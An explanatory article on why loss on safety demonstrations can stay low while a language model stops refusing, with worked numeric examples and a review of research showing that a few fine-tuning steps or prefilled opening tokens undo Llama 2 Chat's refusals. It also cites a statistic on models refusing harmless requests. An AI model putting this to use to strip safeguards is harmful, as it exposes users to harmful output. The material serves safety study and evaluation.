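# Why next-token loss on safety demonstrations can stay low while a model stops refusing

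## How refusals are trained, scored and produced

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines a request, usually because a helpful answer could lead to harm. One standard way to train chat models to refuse is to use written examples called safety demonstrations. Each one pairs a harmful request, such as a request for instructions on breaking into a house, with the refusal the model should give. During training, developers track the loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the words of those refusals. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse, because predicting a refusal that somebody else has written is a different task from producing one.

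### From scores to words

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to whole words.

Given a text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1:

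$$p(v) = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_w e^{u_w}}$$

Here $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding the same amount to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

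The model produces a response one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token from the user's request and any response tokens already picked, then a decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text. This repeats until the rule picks a special token that marks the end of the response. The loop has no separate step for deciding whether to refuse, so a response is a refusal only if the tokens picked form one.

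Greedy decoding, the simplest decoding rule, always picks the most probable token, so the same request always yields the same response. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, often after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. In the textbook example, greedy decoding picks "all" every time, while plain sampling picks "the" in a third of the runs. Under greedy decoding, a token can therefore lose a lot of probability without changing the output, as long as it remains the most probable. When it is barely ahead, a very small further loss can change the output.

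### Training on safety demonstrations

Before a model learns to refuse, developers pretrain it on an enormous amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of requests paired with suitable responses. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the training signal comes only from the response, with the request as context. For each response token, the training procedure takes the probability the model gave it and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable.

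Developers add safety to this procedure by including refusals in the collection. According to an earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), Bianchi and colleagues selected harmful questions from existing datasets, used a language model to paraphrase them and write safe answers, and checked the answers by hand. Mixing as few as 500 of these examples into a large instruction dataset made the resulting models substantially less harmful.

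Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used the same recipe with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests, for which GPT-4o wrote the refusals. After training, two of their models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, refused more than 90% of harmful test requests, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused about 75%. The models also refused over 20% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. One in 21 training examples was a safety demonstration, so a loss computed over the whole mixture would mostly reflect ordinary instructions. A developer who wants to track refusals has to compute the loss on safety demonstrations separately.

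Many safety demonstrations open with a stock phrase, but some sets are more varied. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) used an already instruction-tuned model to write more varied responses, adding to its instructions, "Analyze how and why this instruction is harmful." The responses stayed safe but used a much wider vocabulary. Varied wording is harder to predict, so loss on such a set should be higher even for a model that refuses every time.

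### Scoring a refusal

For a request $x$ and a demonstration refusal made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the per-token loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each next token in the demonstration, measured in nats. Before averaging, a token with probability 1 adds 0 nats, a token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.61.

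Papers differ slightly in how they calculate the loss. Lu and colleagues sum it over the response's tokens in their training objective, so it grows with the length of the response. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) divides by the number of tokens when comparing models. Other researchers prefer perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss and so ranks models in the same order as the average loss.

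The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gives the demonstration's own token. Suppose the demonstration begins with "I" and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.40. The loss at that position is 0.92 nats whether the remaining 0.60 goes to other ways to begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", or to "Sure", which would make the model more likely to comply than refuse.

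The formula also scores each token given the demonstration's earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. Jurafsky and Martin compare training to a guessing game that goes back to Claude Shannon, in which one player guesses a hidden passage word by word and the other supplies the correct word after every wrong guess. Each guess therefore starts from the true text, regardless of earlier mistakes.

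This example uses the refusal "I cannot help with that", counting each word as one token and ignoring punctuation. The invented probabilities below describe a model that has begun to lean towards compliance. The last column shows the context that greedy decoding would build if "Sure" were the most probable first word.

| Demonstration's token | Context in scoring | Probability | Loss (nats) | Context in generation |
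|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | request | 0.40 | 0.92 | request |
| cannot | request + "I" | 0.80 | 0.22 | request + "Sure" |
| help | request + "I cannot" | 0.70 | 0.36 | request + "Sure here" |
| with | request + "I cannot help" | 0.95 | 0.05 | request + "Sure here is" |
| that | request + "I cannot help with" | 0.90 | 0.11 | request + "Sure here is how" |

The average loss is 0.33 nats, the same as if the model had given every word a probability of 0.72. By this measure, the model predicts the refusal fairly well.

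### Generating the response

Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.45 at the first position and "I" a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding chooses "Sure", and the rest of the response depends on the probabilities after "Sure". Scoring doesn't use those probabilities, because it computes the loss from the ones after "I", such as 0.80 for "cannot". Four of the five terms in the average are therefore for tokens that follow "I", which the model did not generate.

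Results are more mixed under sampling. The model opens with "I" in 40% of runs, with "Sure" in 45% and with something else in the rest. The chance of reproducing all five words of the demonstration is the product of their probabilities, or about 19%, so even runs that begin with "I" often depart from its wording. Many of the other runs may still refuse in different words, such as "I can't assist with this", so a mismatch with the demonstration does not show that the model complied.

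Changing a single word also changes the predictions for the words after it. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared texts that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". On two grammar tasks, the differing words explained at most half of the change in perplexity. The rest came from later words that were the same in both texts.

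*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows how much refusals depend on their opening words. Llama 2 7B Chat, which has had safety training, began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set. When the researchers inserted "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of responses from the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could continue a refusal once it had been started, and teacher forcing supplies that start at every position after the first few. The experiment judged generated text and did not compute the loss on refusals, so applying its results to loss is an inference, but they suggest that good predictions late in a refusal are weak evidence that the model would have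 begun it.

The gap between the contexts a model sees in training and those it meets in generation is known as exposure bias, and researchers have disagreed about how much it matters. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) argues that a model with enough capacity could match the training text under teacher forcing, so the real issue is how a model generalises to contexts it has not seen. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) acknowledges studies on both sides, but presents analysis and experiments in which errors accumulate over a generated text and perplexity does not reflect them. Refusals can fail whichever side is right, because a single early word can steer the response away from a refusal without a gradual build-up of small errors.

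### Measuring behaviour

To find out what a model does, researchers have to let it respond and then classify the responses. The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines. The harmful-response rate is the share that it answers with harmful content, as judged by a person or another model. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a confused or evasive reply may be neither a refusal nor harmful. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) therefore measured them with different classifiers, WildGuard for refusals and LlamaGuard-3 for unsafe responses.

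The line between harmful and harmless depends on the judge. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each response was harmful, while *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* scores responses from 1 to 5 and counts those with a score of 3 or higher as harmful. Harmfulness rates from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable, and judges also make mistakes.

Lu and colleagues tracked a measure intermediate between loss and behaviour, refusal probability, which is the total probability that a model gives to a fixed list of refusals. While they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose to about 10% for ordinary requests, such as a question about how hurricanes form. At that level, greedy decoding would normally produce no refusal, whereas sampling would produce one in about one response in ten.

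Another such measurement is the KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ of two models it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it becomes large when $Q$ assigns little probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. Unlike the loss, which depends only on the probability of the token in the demonstration, the KL divergence compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can compute it at each position, for instance to see where in a response fine-tuning has changed a model most.

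### Why developers watch the loss

People rely on the loss even when behavioural measures are available, mainly because it takes less work to compute. The demonstration is known in advance, so the model can score all its tokens in a single pass, while a generated response takes a separate step for each new token and must then be judged. Jurafsky and Martin call constant human rating expensive, inconvenient and tiresome, and a model that serves as judge needs careful instructions and a check against human experts. The loss also changes smoothly with every small change in the probabilities. Under greedy decoding, each request is either refused or not, so on a test set of 330 requests the refusal rate can only move in steps of 0.3 percentage points.

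Loss has also tracked benchmark performance well, at least in pretraining. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), plotting benchmark performance against loss on held-out text produced a single curve for models of different sizes, trained with different strategies for stretching limited data. Modest differences in loss can accompany large differences in capability. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) reports losses of 3.13 nats for a model with 180 million parameters and 2.79 for one with 650 million, and describes the larger model as substantially more capable. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a practical reason to treat loss as the primary measure: at 150 million parameters, individual benchmark scores were too noisy to rank similar methods. The model with the lowest loss at that size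 came second in average accuracy.

Loss is a less reliable guide to performance in fine-tuning. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and often keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out examples. Chang and colleagues tested this practice on 75 training runs, most of them in mathematics, and found that it produced slightly less accurate models than keeping the last checkpoint, by 0.76 percentage points. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a starker mismatch for models that carry out tasks as agents. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss was lowest after the first pass through the data, yet the checkpoint that did best on the task always came from the third pass or later.

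*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) offers one explanation. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on the same data 64 times, and its benchmark results kept improving after its loss on held-out text began to rise. They point out that loss depends on the absolute probability of the right answer, while a multiple-choice score depends only on whether that answer is more probable than the wrong ones. Greedy decoding likewise depends only on which token is most probable, as when it picks "Sure" over "I".

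These fine-tuning results concern mathematics, common-sense questions and agent tasks, where the outcome seldom depends on the first word. Whether a model refuses often does depend on it, but the loss weights that word the same as every other. A low loss means that the model, on average, predicts each token of the demonstration well given the earlier ones, which does not guarantee that it will refuse when it has to generate the first word itself.

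## A worked example: one changed word in a 100-token refusal

This example uses invented numbers to show how little the loss can change when a model goes from refusing to complying. Suppose a safety demonstration contains a 100-token refusal that begins "I cannot help with that". The model starts its response with either "I" and refuses, or "Sure" and complies. It gives "I" a probability of $p$ and "Sure" the remaining $1-p$. Each of the other 99 tokens in the demonstration has a loss of 0.20 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82.

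The mean loss over the refusal's $T = 100$ tokens is

$$L = \frac{-\ln p + 99 \times 0.20}{100}$$

If further training moves the opener's probability from $p$ to $p'$ and changes nothing else, the terms for the other 99 tokens cancel, which leaves

$$L' - L = \frac{\ln(p/p')}{T}$$

The refusal margin at the first token is the log-odds of refusing, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With only two candidates, it equals the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". Under greedy decoding, the model refuses when the margin is positive and complies when it is negative. The length of the refusal doesn't affect the margin, but averaging the loss over all the tokens divides any change in the first token's loss by that length.

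| Model | Probability of "I" | Loss per later token | Mean loss | Refusal margin | Greedy decoding | Refusals when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, before | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.204 | +0.20 | refuses | 55% |
| Near-tie, after | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.206 | −0.20 | complies | 45% |
| Large change, before | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.198 | +3.89 | refuses | 98% |
| Large change, after | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.237 | −3.89 | complies | 2% |
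| Large change, later tokens improved | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.188 | −3.89 | complies | 2% |

A loss of about 0.20 is realistic for fine-tuning. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned four models on worked solutions to maths problems, and the training loss on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 settled at 0.2 to 0.3 nats. The loss varied widely between tokens. In one of the models, about 75% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 nats, while words that steer the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Another", averaged about 1.5 nats. Loss is also uneven within refusals. In Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, two Llama models without safety training predicted the later tokens of 256 refusals much more confidently than the first few. The example gives all 99 later tokens the same loss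 to keep the sums simple, since only their total of 19.8 nats affects the mean.

The decision token can come after the first token. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals produced by greedy decoding opened with "I'm sorry, but I", so the word that made the response a refusal came later. The formula for the change in mean loss is the same wherever the decision token falls.

### A near-tie

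If $p$ falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the margin falls from +0.20 to −0.20, and the mean loss rises by $\ln(0.55/0.45)/100$, or 0.002 nats. With greedy decoding, the model goes from always refusing this request to always complying with it. If the model instead samples at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities as they are, its refusal rate falls by only 10 percentage points.

Greedy decoding switches to a different token exactly when some rival gains more on the leading token than the gap between their logits (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*). "Sure" began 0.20 behind and gained 0.40, so it took the lead. If the model had started at $p = 0.98$, the same shift would have reduced its margin only from 3.89 to 3.49. Greedy decoding would still refuse, and sampled refusals would drop from 98% to 97%. Small shifts in the logits therefore flip only requests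 that were already close to a tie.

Near-ties are a minority of token choices in ordinary text. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (van den Bosch, 2026) compared plain greedy decoding with a faster method that should match it apart from rounding errors. The outputs were identical in 94% of 2,700 generations. Wherever they diverged, the top two tokens were within 0.023 logits of each other, against a median gap of 3.0. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) found gaps of 0.25 or less, which would include the invented near-tie, at 5.6% of positions on a set of maths problems and at 10% to 11% on two sets of science questions.

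Neither paper covers the openings of refusals, where near-ties could be rarer or more common. But if a model stops refusing across a whole test set under greedy decoding, either many of the requests were already near a tie or their margins changed a lot.

The greedy decoding result also depends on the assumption that "Sure" takes all the remaining probability. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats a single rival as the hardest case for a token to beat. If "I" had a probability of 0.45 and two compliant openers, "Sure" and "Here", had 0.275 each, greedy decoding would still refuse every time, while sampling would comply in 55% of runs.

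### A large change

If $p$ instead falls from 0.98 to 0.02, the margin shifts by 7.8 and the model complies in 98% of sampled runs as well as under greedy decoding. The gap between loss and behaviour therefore no longer depends on the threshold. The loss at the first token rises from 0.02 to 3.91 nats, but the mean loss over the 100 tokens rises only from 0.198 to 0.237.

A developer watching this one demonstration might well notice a 20% rise in loss. If the same thing happened to one in ten requests in a test set, the mean loss for the set would go from 0.198 to 0.202, which is much easier to miss. The rise is also smaller for longer refusals. With 300 tokens, it would be 0.013 for a single demonstration. Even if the probability of "I" fell to one in ten thousand, the mean loss over 100 tokens would be only 0.29.

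Averaging can hide a wrong token almost completely. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a broad class of transformer models whose task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model copies a long string confidently, changing one digit of the string barely affects its predictions, so it outputs the original string and gets the changed digit wrong. That error can add only a limited amount to the total loss, so its effect on the mean shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, with some noise, when asked to copy strings.

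Similar effects appear in ordinary text. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* argues that perplexity is unreliable for long documents because averaging over all tokens obscures the few that matter. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens during pretraining. Each token's loss tended to drop over a short stretch of training, but the drops came at different times, so the average curve was smooth.

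### Better predictions later in the refusal

In both calculations so far, the loss rose when refusals fell, but it can also fall with them. Suppose the probability of "I" still falls from 0.98 to 0.02, but the same training improves the model's predictions of the other 99 tokens, so that the loss on each is 0.15 nats instead of 0.20. Each token's probability rises only from 0.82 to 0.86, but together these improvements reduce the total loss by 4.95 nats, more than the 3.89 that "I" adds. The mean loss falls from 0.198 to 0.188 while refusals fall from 98% to 2%.

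An improvement of 0.04 nats per later token would offset the loss added by the collapse in the opener's probability. In the near-tie example, 0.002 nats per token would be enough. Judging by the loss curve alone, the model would then seem to predict refusals at least as well as before.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a real case in which loss fell while a behaviour got worse. They tested Pythia 160M, a small language model with publicly available checkpoints, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in pretraining, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on only 32% of prompts, worse than guessing. Yet its loss on a fixed sample of pretraining text fell at every checkpoint around that point, from 3.73 to 2.68 nats.

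This case matches the invented example less closely, because the loss was measured on general text, not on the sentences about names. The model also recovered later and got nearly all the prompts right. But the case still shows that a model's average prediction can improve during a real training run while a particular choice gets worse.

### Scoring only the first token

A developer could avoid the effects of averaging and offsetting gains by recording the loss at the first token alone. The large change would then be obvious, but the near-tie would be harder to spot. The first token's loss would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 nats, and those two numbers don't show where greedy decoding flips.

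Averaging the loss over requests can also hide a rise in compliance. Veličković and colleagues derive a formula for the loss of a model that is equally confident in all its answers, right or wrong, and it applies directly to a choice between "I" and "Sure". Suppose one checkpoint refuses 90% of harmful requests under greedy decoding. It gives "I" a probability of 0.6 on the requests it refuses and 0.4 on the rest, so its mean loss at the first token is 0.55. A later checkpoint refuses only 80% but is more confident, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its mean loss is lower, at 0.50, although it complies with twice as many harmful requests.

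The result depends on the decoding rule. Under sampling, refusals rise from 58% to 68% between the two checkpoints, so the loss would have correctly indicated the change in refusals under sampling but not under greedy decoding.

Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to report whether a string of digits contained an odd number of ones, and found that whether loss tracked accuracy depended on the length of the test strings. On new strings of the lengths used in training, checkpoints with lower loss were nearly always more accurate, and the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94. On much longer strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses. Loss might also be a poor guide to whether a model refuses harmful requests unlike those in the safety demonstrations, though the experiment did not involve refusals.

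### Text the loss never covers

These calculations all assume that "Sure" leads to compliance, but the loss doesn't measure what the model writes after "Sure". Two models could give exactly the same probability to every token in the demonstration, including 0.02 for "I". After "Sure", one might write "here is how" and the other "I understand why you're asking, but I can't help with this". Both would have the same loss on each of the 100 tokens, and so the same mean loss of 0.237, but the first would refuse 2% of the time and the second almost always.

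If each subsequent token of the demonstration has a probability of 0.82, sampled responses that open with "I" also diverge from it after four or five more tokens on average.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme version of this. They kept a model's weights fixed and adjusted a single input vector until the model could predict a chosen text from it. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.1% of the tokens right under teacher forcing, but reproduced only 0.4% of them under greedy decoding from the same vector. The teacher-forcing errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, so under greedy decoding the model started off wrong and never returned to the chosen text.

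Exact reproduction is a much stricter test than refusal. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems in two number formats, whose rounding errors differ slightly. The two versions wrote identical text for only 26% of the problems, but their programs had the same test outcome for 98%, so most changed tokens did not affect the result. A decision token is an exception, and its position in the text does not identify it.

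### When a low loss does guarantee a refusal

A sufficiently low mean loss does settle what greedy decoding will do. No token can have a negative loss, so no single token can cost more than the total for the whole refusal, which is $TL$. If that total is below $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, every token in the demonstration has a probability above one half and no rival can beat it. Greedy decoding then picks the demonstration's first token. That gives it the same context as in scoring, so it also picks the second token, and so on to the end. The condition on the mean loss is

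$$L < \frac{\ln 2}{T}$$

For a 100-token refusal, the limit is 0.0069 nats. The invented losses of around 0.20 are nearly 30 times higher. At a mean loss of 0.20, as many as 28 of the 100 tokens could have a probability of one half or less, and the opener could be one of them.

In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) use the same probability threshold of one half for individual tokens. The mean loss must be below $0.693/T$ to guarantee that every token is above this threshold. A mean below 0.693 is not enough, as the model with a mean of 0.237 shows. Xu and colleagues trained models to memorise texts exactly and found many cases in which the mean loss was close to zero but the model got almost none of the tokens right when it generated the text. This happened because a few tokens had stayed below one half. In one set of runs, a single position accounted for 28% of the first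 errors.

They then focused training on the tokens below the threshold. One version of this method raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact recall of phone-book entries from 59% to 100%, using the largest set of trainable weights they tried for that model.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At $p = 0.98$, greedy decoding reproduces the entire invented refusal even though the mean loss is 0.198, because every token has a probability above one half. Checking the tokens one by one confirms this, but the mean loss does not. The mean over a whole test set is even weaker evidence. For 330 demonstrations of 100 tokens each, it would have to be below 0.00002 nats to rule out a failure on any of them.

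For sampling at temperature 1, the mean loss also fixes the chance of producing the exact demonstration:

$$P(\text{exact demonstration}) = e^{-TL}$$

The demonstration is itself a refusal, so the model must refuse at least as often as it produces the demonstration. A mean loss of 0.0069 guarantees refusal at least half the time, and guaranteeing 90% would take a mean loss of about 0.001. At a mean loss of 0.20, the guaranteed refusal rate is only $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion.

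A probability this small is normal for an exact text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a passage can be improbable even if each of its tokens has a probability of 0.9. The chance of reproducing 100 such tokens would be about one in 38,000. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a minimum probability of 0.001 as very conservative in research on memorised text. Exact wording matters in that research, but a refusal needs no particular wording, so the true probability of refusing can be far above the bound. In the large-change example, the bound is practically zero whether the model refuses 98% or 2% of the time.

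### A refusal in different words

Loss can also rise without the model refusing less often. Suppose further training leads the model to apologise first. The probability of "I" falls from 0.98 to 0.02, as in the large change, but "Sorry" now has a probability of 0.97 and "Sure" has 0.01. If responses that open with "Sorry" go on to refuse, the model refuses 99% of the time. Its mean loss still rises from 0.198 to 0.237, as it did when the model stopped refusing. The refusal margin, which has to count both refusing openers, rises slightly, from 3.9 to 4.6.

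The rest of the old wording may also become harder to predict. If the loss on each later token rose to 0.40 nats, the mean loss would more than double, to 0.44, with no effect on refusals. Lyu and colleagues note that a probability of around 0.5 for one exact token is already high in open-ended text, because there are usually many ways to say the same thing.

The loss can also fall without making refusals much more likely. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (2026) proves that training on a single reference answer lowers the score of every alternative, including equally valid ones. The reduction is proportional to the alternative's probability, so the score of a common valid alternative falls more than that of a rare bad one.

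Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.50, "Sorry" has 0.48 and "Sure" has 0.02, and the demonstration begins with "I". One training step of size 1, applied directly to the three logits, changes the probabilities to 0.72, 0.26 and 0.017. Nearly all the gain for "I" comes from "Sorry". The loss at the first token falls from 0.69 to 0.32 nats, while the chance of a refusal rises only from 98.0% to 98.3%.

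## Six training steps that undid refusals in Llama 2 Chat

In 2024, Qi and colleagues got a result similar to the worked example when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before this fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests in a test set. After six updates to its weights, it gave them to 87.9%. By then, its predictions had changed most for the first few tokens of the response.

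Earlier papers had shown that brief fine-tuning can undo safety training, and that a chat model's predictions get closer to its base model's as a response goes on. Qi and colleagues argued that the second finding helps explain the first. Later researchers have repeated their measurements on newer models, proposed reasons for the pattern and retested their two remedies, with mixed results.

### How much depended on the opening

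Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. Gemma 7B 1.1 IT, a chat model from Google, behaved similarly, opening 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

Forcing the base version of Llama 2 7B to begin its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the harmful-response rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. "I am unable" cut it to 8.1%, and "I apologize" to 14.4%. Adding "but I cannot" may have helped so much because an apology alone can still lead into an answer.

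Llama 2 Chat almost never began a harmful answer on its own, but it often continued one when Qi and colleagues supplied the opening tokens. It produced harmful content for 42.1% of requests after five such tokens and for 57.0% after 40.

The KL divergence between the chat and base models' next-token predictions shows the same pattern. The researchers measured it at each position in harmful answers to the 330 test requests, and it was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. Safety training therefore changed the later predictions too, but by much less.

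Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identified the 50 tokens that the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B favoured most relative to its base version when responding to harmful requests. "I", "'m" and "cannot" were in the top ten. Adding 5 to the logits of these tokens in the base model cut its harmful-response rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. A small set of tokens can therefore control whether this model refuses, but the experiment doesn't show that their position matters, because the boost applied throughout the response.

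### From 1.5% to 87.9%

In the six-step run, the harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Training for much longer on the same examples raised it only to 88.9%, so nearly all of the increase came in the first six updates.

GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only responses that scored 5 counted as harmful. The 12.1% that scored lower after six updates may therefore include partly harmful answers as well as refusals.

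The decoding rule may have made the change look more abrupt. Qi and colleagues sampled the responses with a top-p setting of 0.6, which limits each choice to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.6. Suppose every refusal opened with "I" and every other response with "Sure". The model would always refuse while "I" had a probability above about 0.6 and always comply once it fell below about 0.4. Under plain sampling, the same fall would reduce refusals by only 20 percentage points. The harmful-response rates alone don't show how far the underlying probabilities moved.

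### What the three plots measured

To see where the training had acted, the researchers plotted three quantities by position in the response.

The first was the loss on the 100 harmful answers used for training. Initially, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The chat model assigned very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, but predicted the rest much better once teacher forcing supplied the opening.

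The second was the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss at each position pushes on the model's weights. It was also largest at the first few positions.

The third was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original, measured on the fine-tuned model's own responses to the harmful test requests. The divergence grew most at the first few tokens and was already large there after a few updates.

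Qi and colleagues did not report the loss on refusals for this run. The loss they plotted measures how well the model predicts harmful answers, so it should fall as the model becomes more harmful. A developer who knew what the data contained would have had no reason to find that fall reassuring.

The run is therefore only indirect evidence that loss on safety demonstrations stays low while refusals disappear. It shows that behaviour can collapse while the largest changes in prediction are confined to a few positions. As in the worked example, averaging would make such a change hard to see, especially in long refusals. One refusal quoted in the paper, to a request for instructions on breaking into a house, is 325 tokens long.

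But predictions for other tokens in the refusal may well have changed too. The KL plot can't show whether they did, because by the sixth update the model's own responses were mostly harmful answers. Predictions for the later words of a refusal could have improved or worsened without affecting the plot.

Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring the mean loss on whole refusals. They fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems mixed with harmful examples and tracked the average probability of their 50 refusal-related tokens on harmful requests. This probability fell along with the share of safe responses. In a separate measurement, the logits of these tokens dropped rapidly at each of the first four positions. These results suggest that a measure focused on refusal-related tokens can reflect the decline in refusals, but they don't show how the mean loss on whole refusals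 changed.

### Damage from harmless data

Training on harmless data also weakened Llama 2 Chat's refusals just as early. After ten updates on a set of dialogue summaries, the harmful-response rate had risen from 1.5% to 22.1%, and after more than 600 updates it was only 25.5%. For a set of database queries, the rate was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end of training.

Qi and colleagues suggest the cause was a mismatch in how responses begin. Llama 2 Chat assigned very high probability to starting a helpful response with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the training examples began with the summary or query itself. The first tokens of these examples therefore produced large gradients, which may have disrupted the openings of refusals as well.

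One control experiment supports this explanation. Starting with very small updates and increasing them over the first ten steps, a common practice called warm-up, reduced the average harmful-response rate from 23.4% to 3.8% after training on summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% after training on database queries. Large early updates therefore seem to explain much of the damage from harmless data. Training on the 100 harmful examples undid refusals even with warm-up, which made no difference to the 89.4% rate.

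Some models were affected much less. Gemma's harmful-response rate rose only from 1.8% to 2.0% after training on the summaries. Wang and colleagues found little change in Qwen2.5 7B after training it to classify news articles, with harmful responses rising from 7% to 8% on one test set. The effect also depends on the choice of examples. *DataShield* (2026) ranked harmless training examples by how likely they were to weaken safety. Training on the high-risk examples substantially changed a model's predictions on harmful requests, especially for the first tokens of the response, while training on the low-risk ones changed them very little.

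### Why training acts mostly on the first tokens

Lyu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Once a response has begun, a model can often predict how it will continue, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. Their proof idealises this by assuming that, beyond some position in the response, the base model gives each token of the training example a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small.

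The first step, a lemma, concerns the softmax. Let $p$ be the list of next-token probabilities, and let $A$ be the matrix that records how much each probability changes when each logit changes slightly:

$$A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

The diagonal entries are $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the others are $-p_ip_j$. If one token has nearly all the probability, every entry is close to zero, so small changes to the logits barely affect the probabilities. The lemma states this as a bound on the sum of the squared entries:

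$$\|A\|_F^2 < 2\epsilon$$

All the eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of its squared entries can't exceed the sum of its diagonal entries. The diagonal entries sum to $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, which is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^2$ and therefore less than $2\epsilon$.

The next step, a proposition, extends this from the logits to the model's weights. The weights affect the probabilities only by changing the logits. If $C$ is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the weights, the chain rule gives

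$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. For supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss at a late position is therefore below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$. A second proposition gives a similar result for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. Lyu and colleagues then show that the late gradients stay small over a fixed number of sufficiently small updates. Each update changes the late predictions only slightly, so the starting assumption continues to hold in a weaker form.

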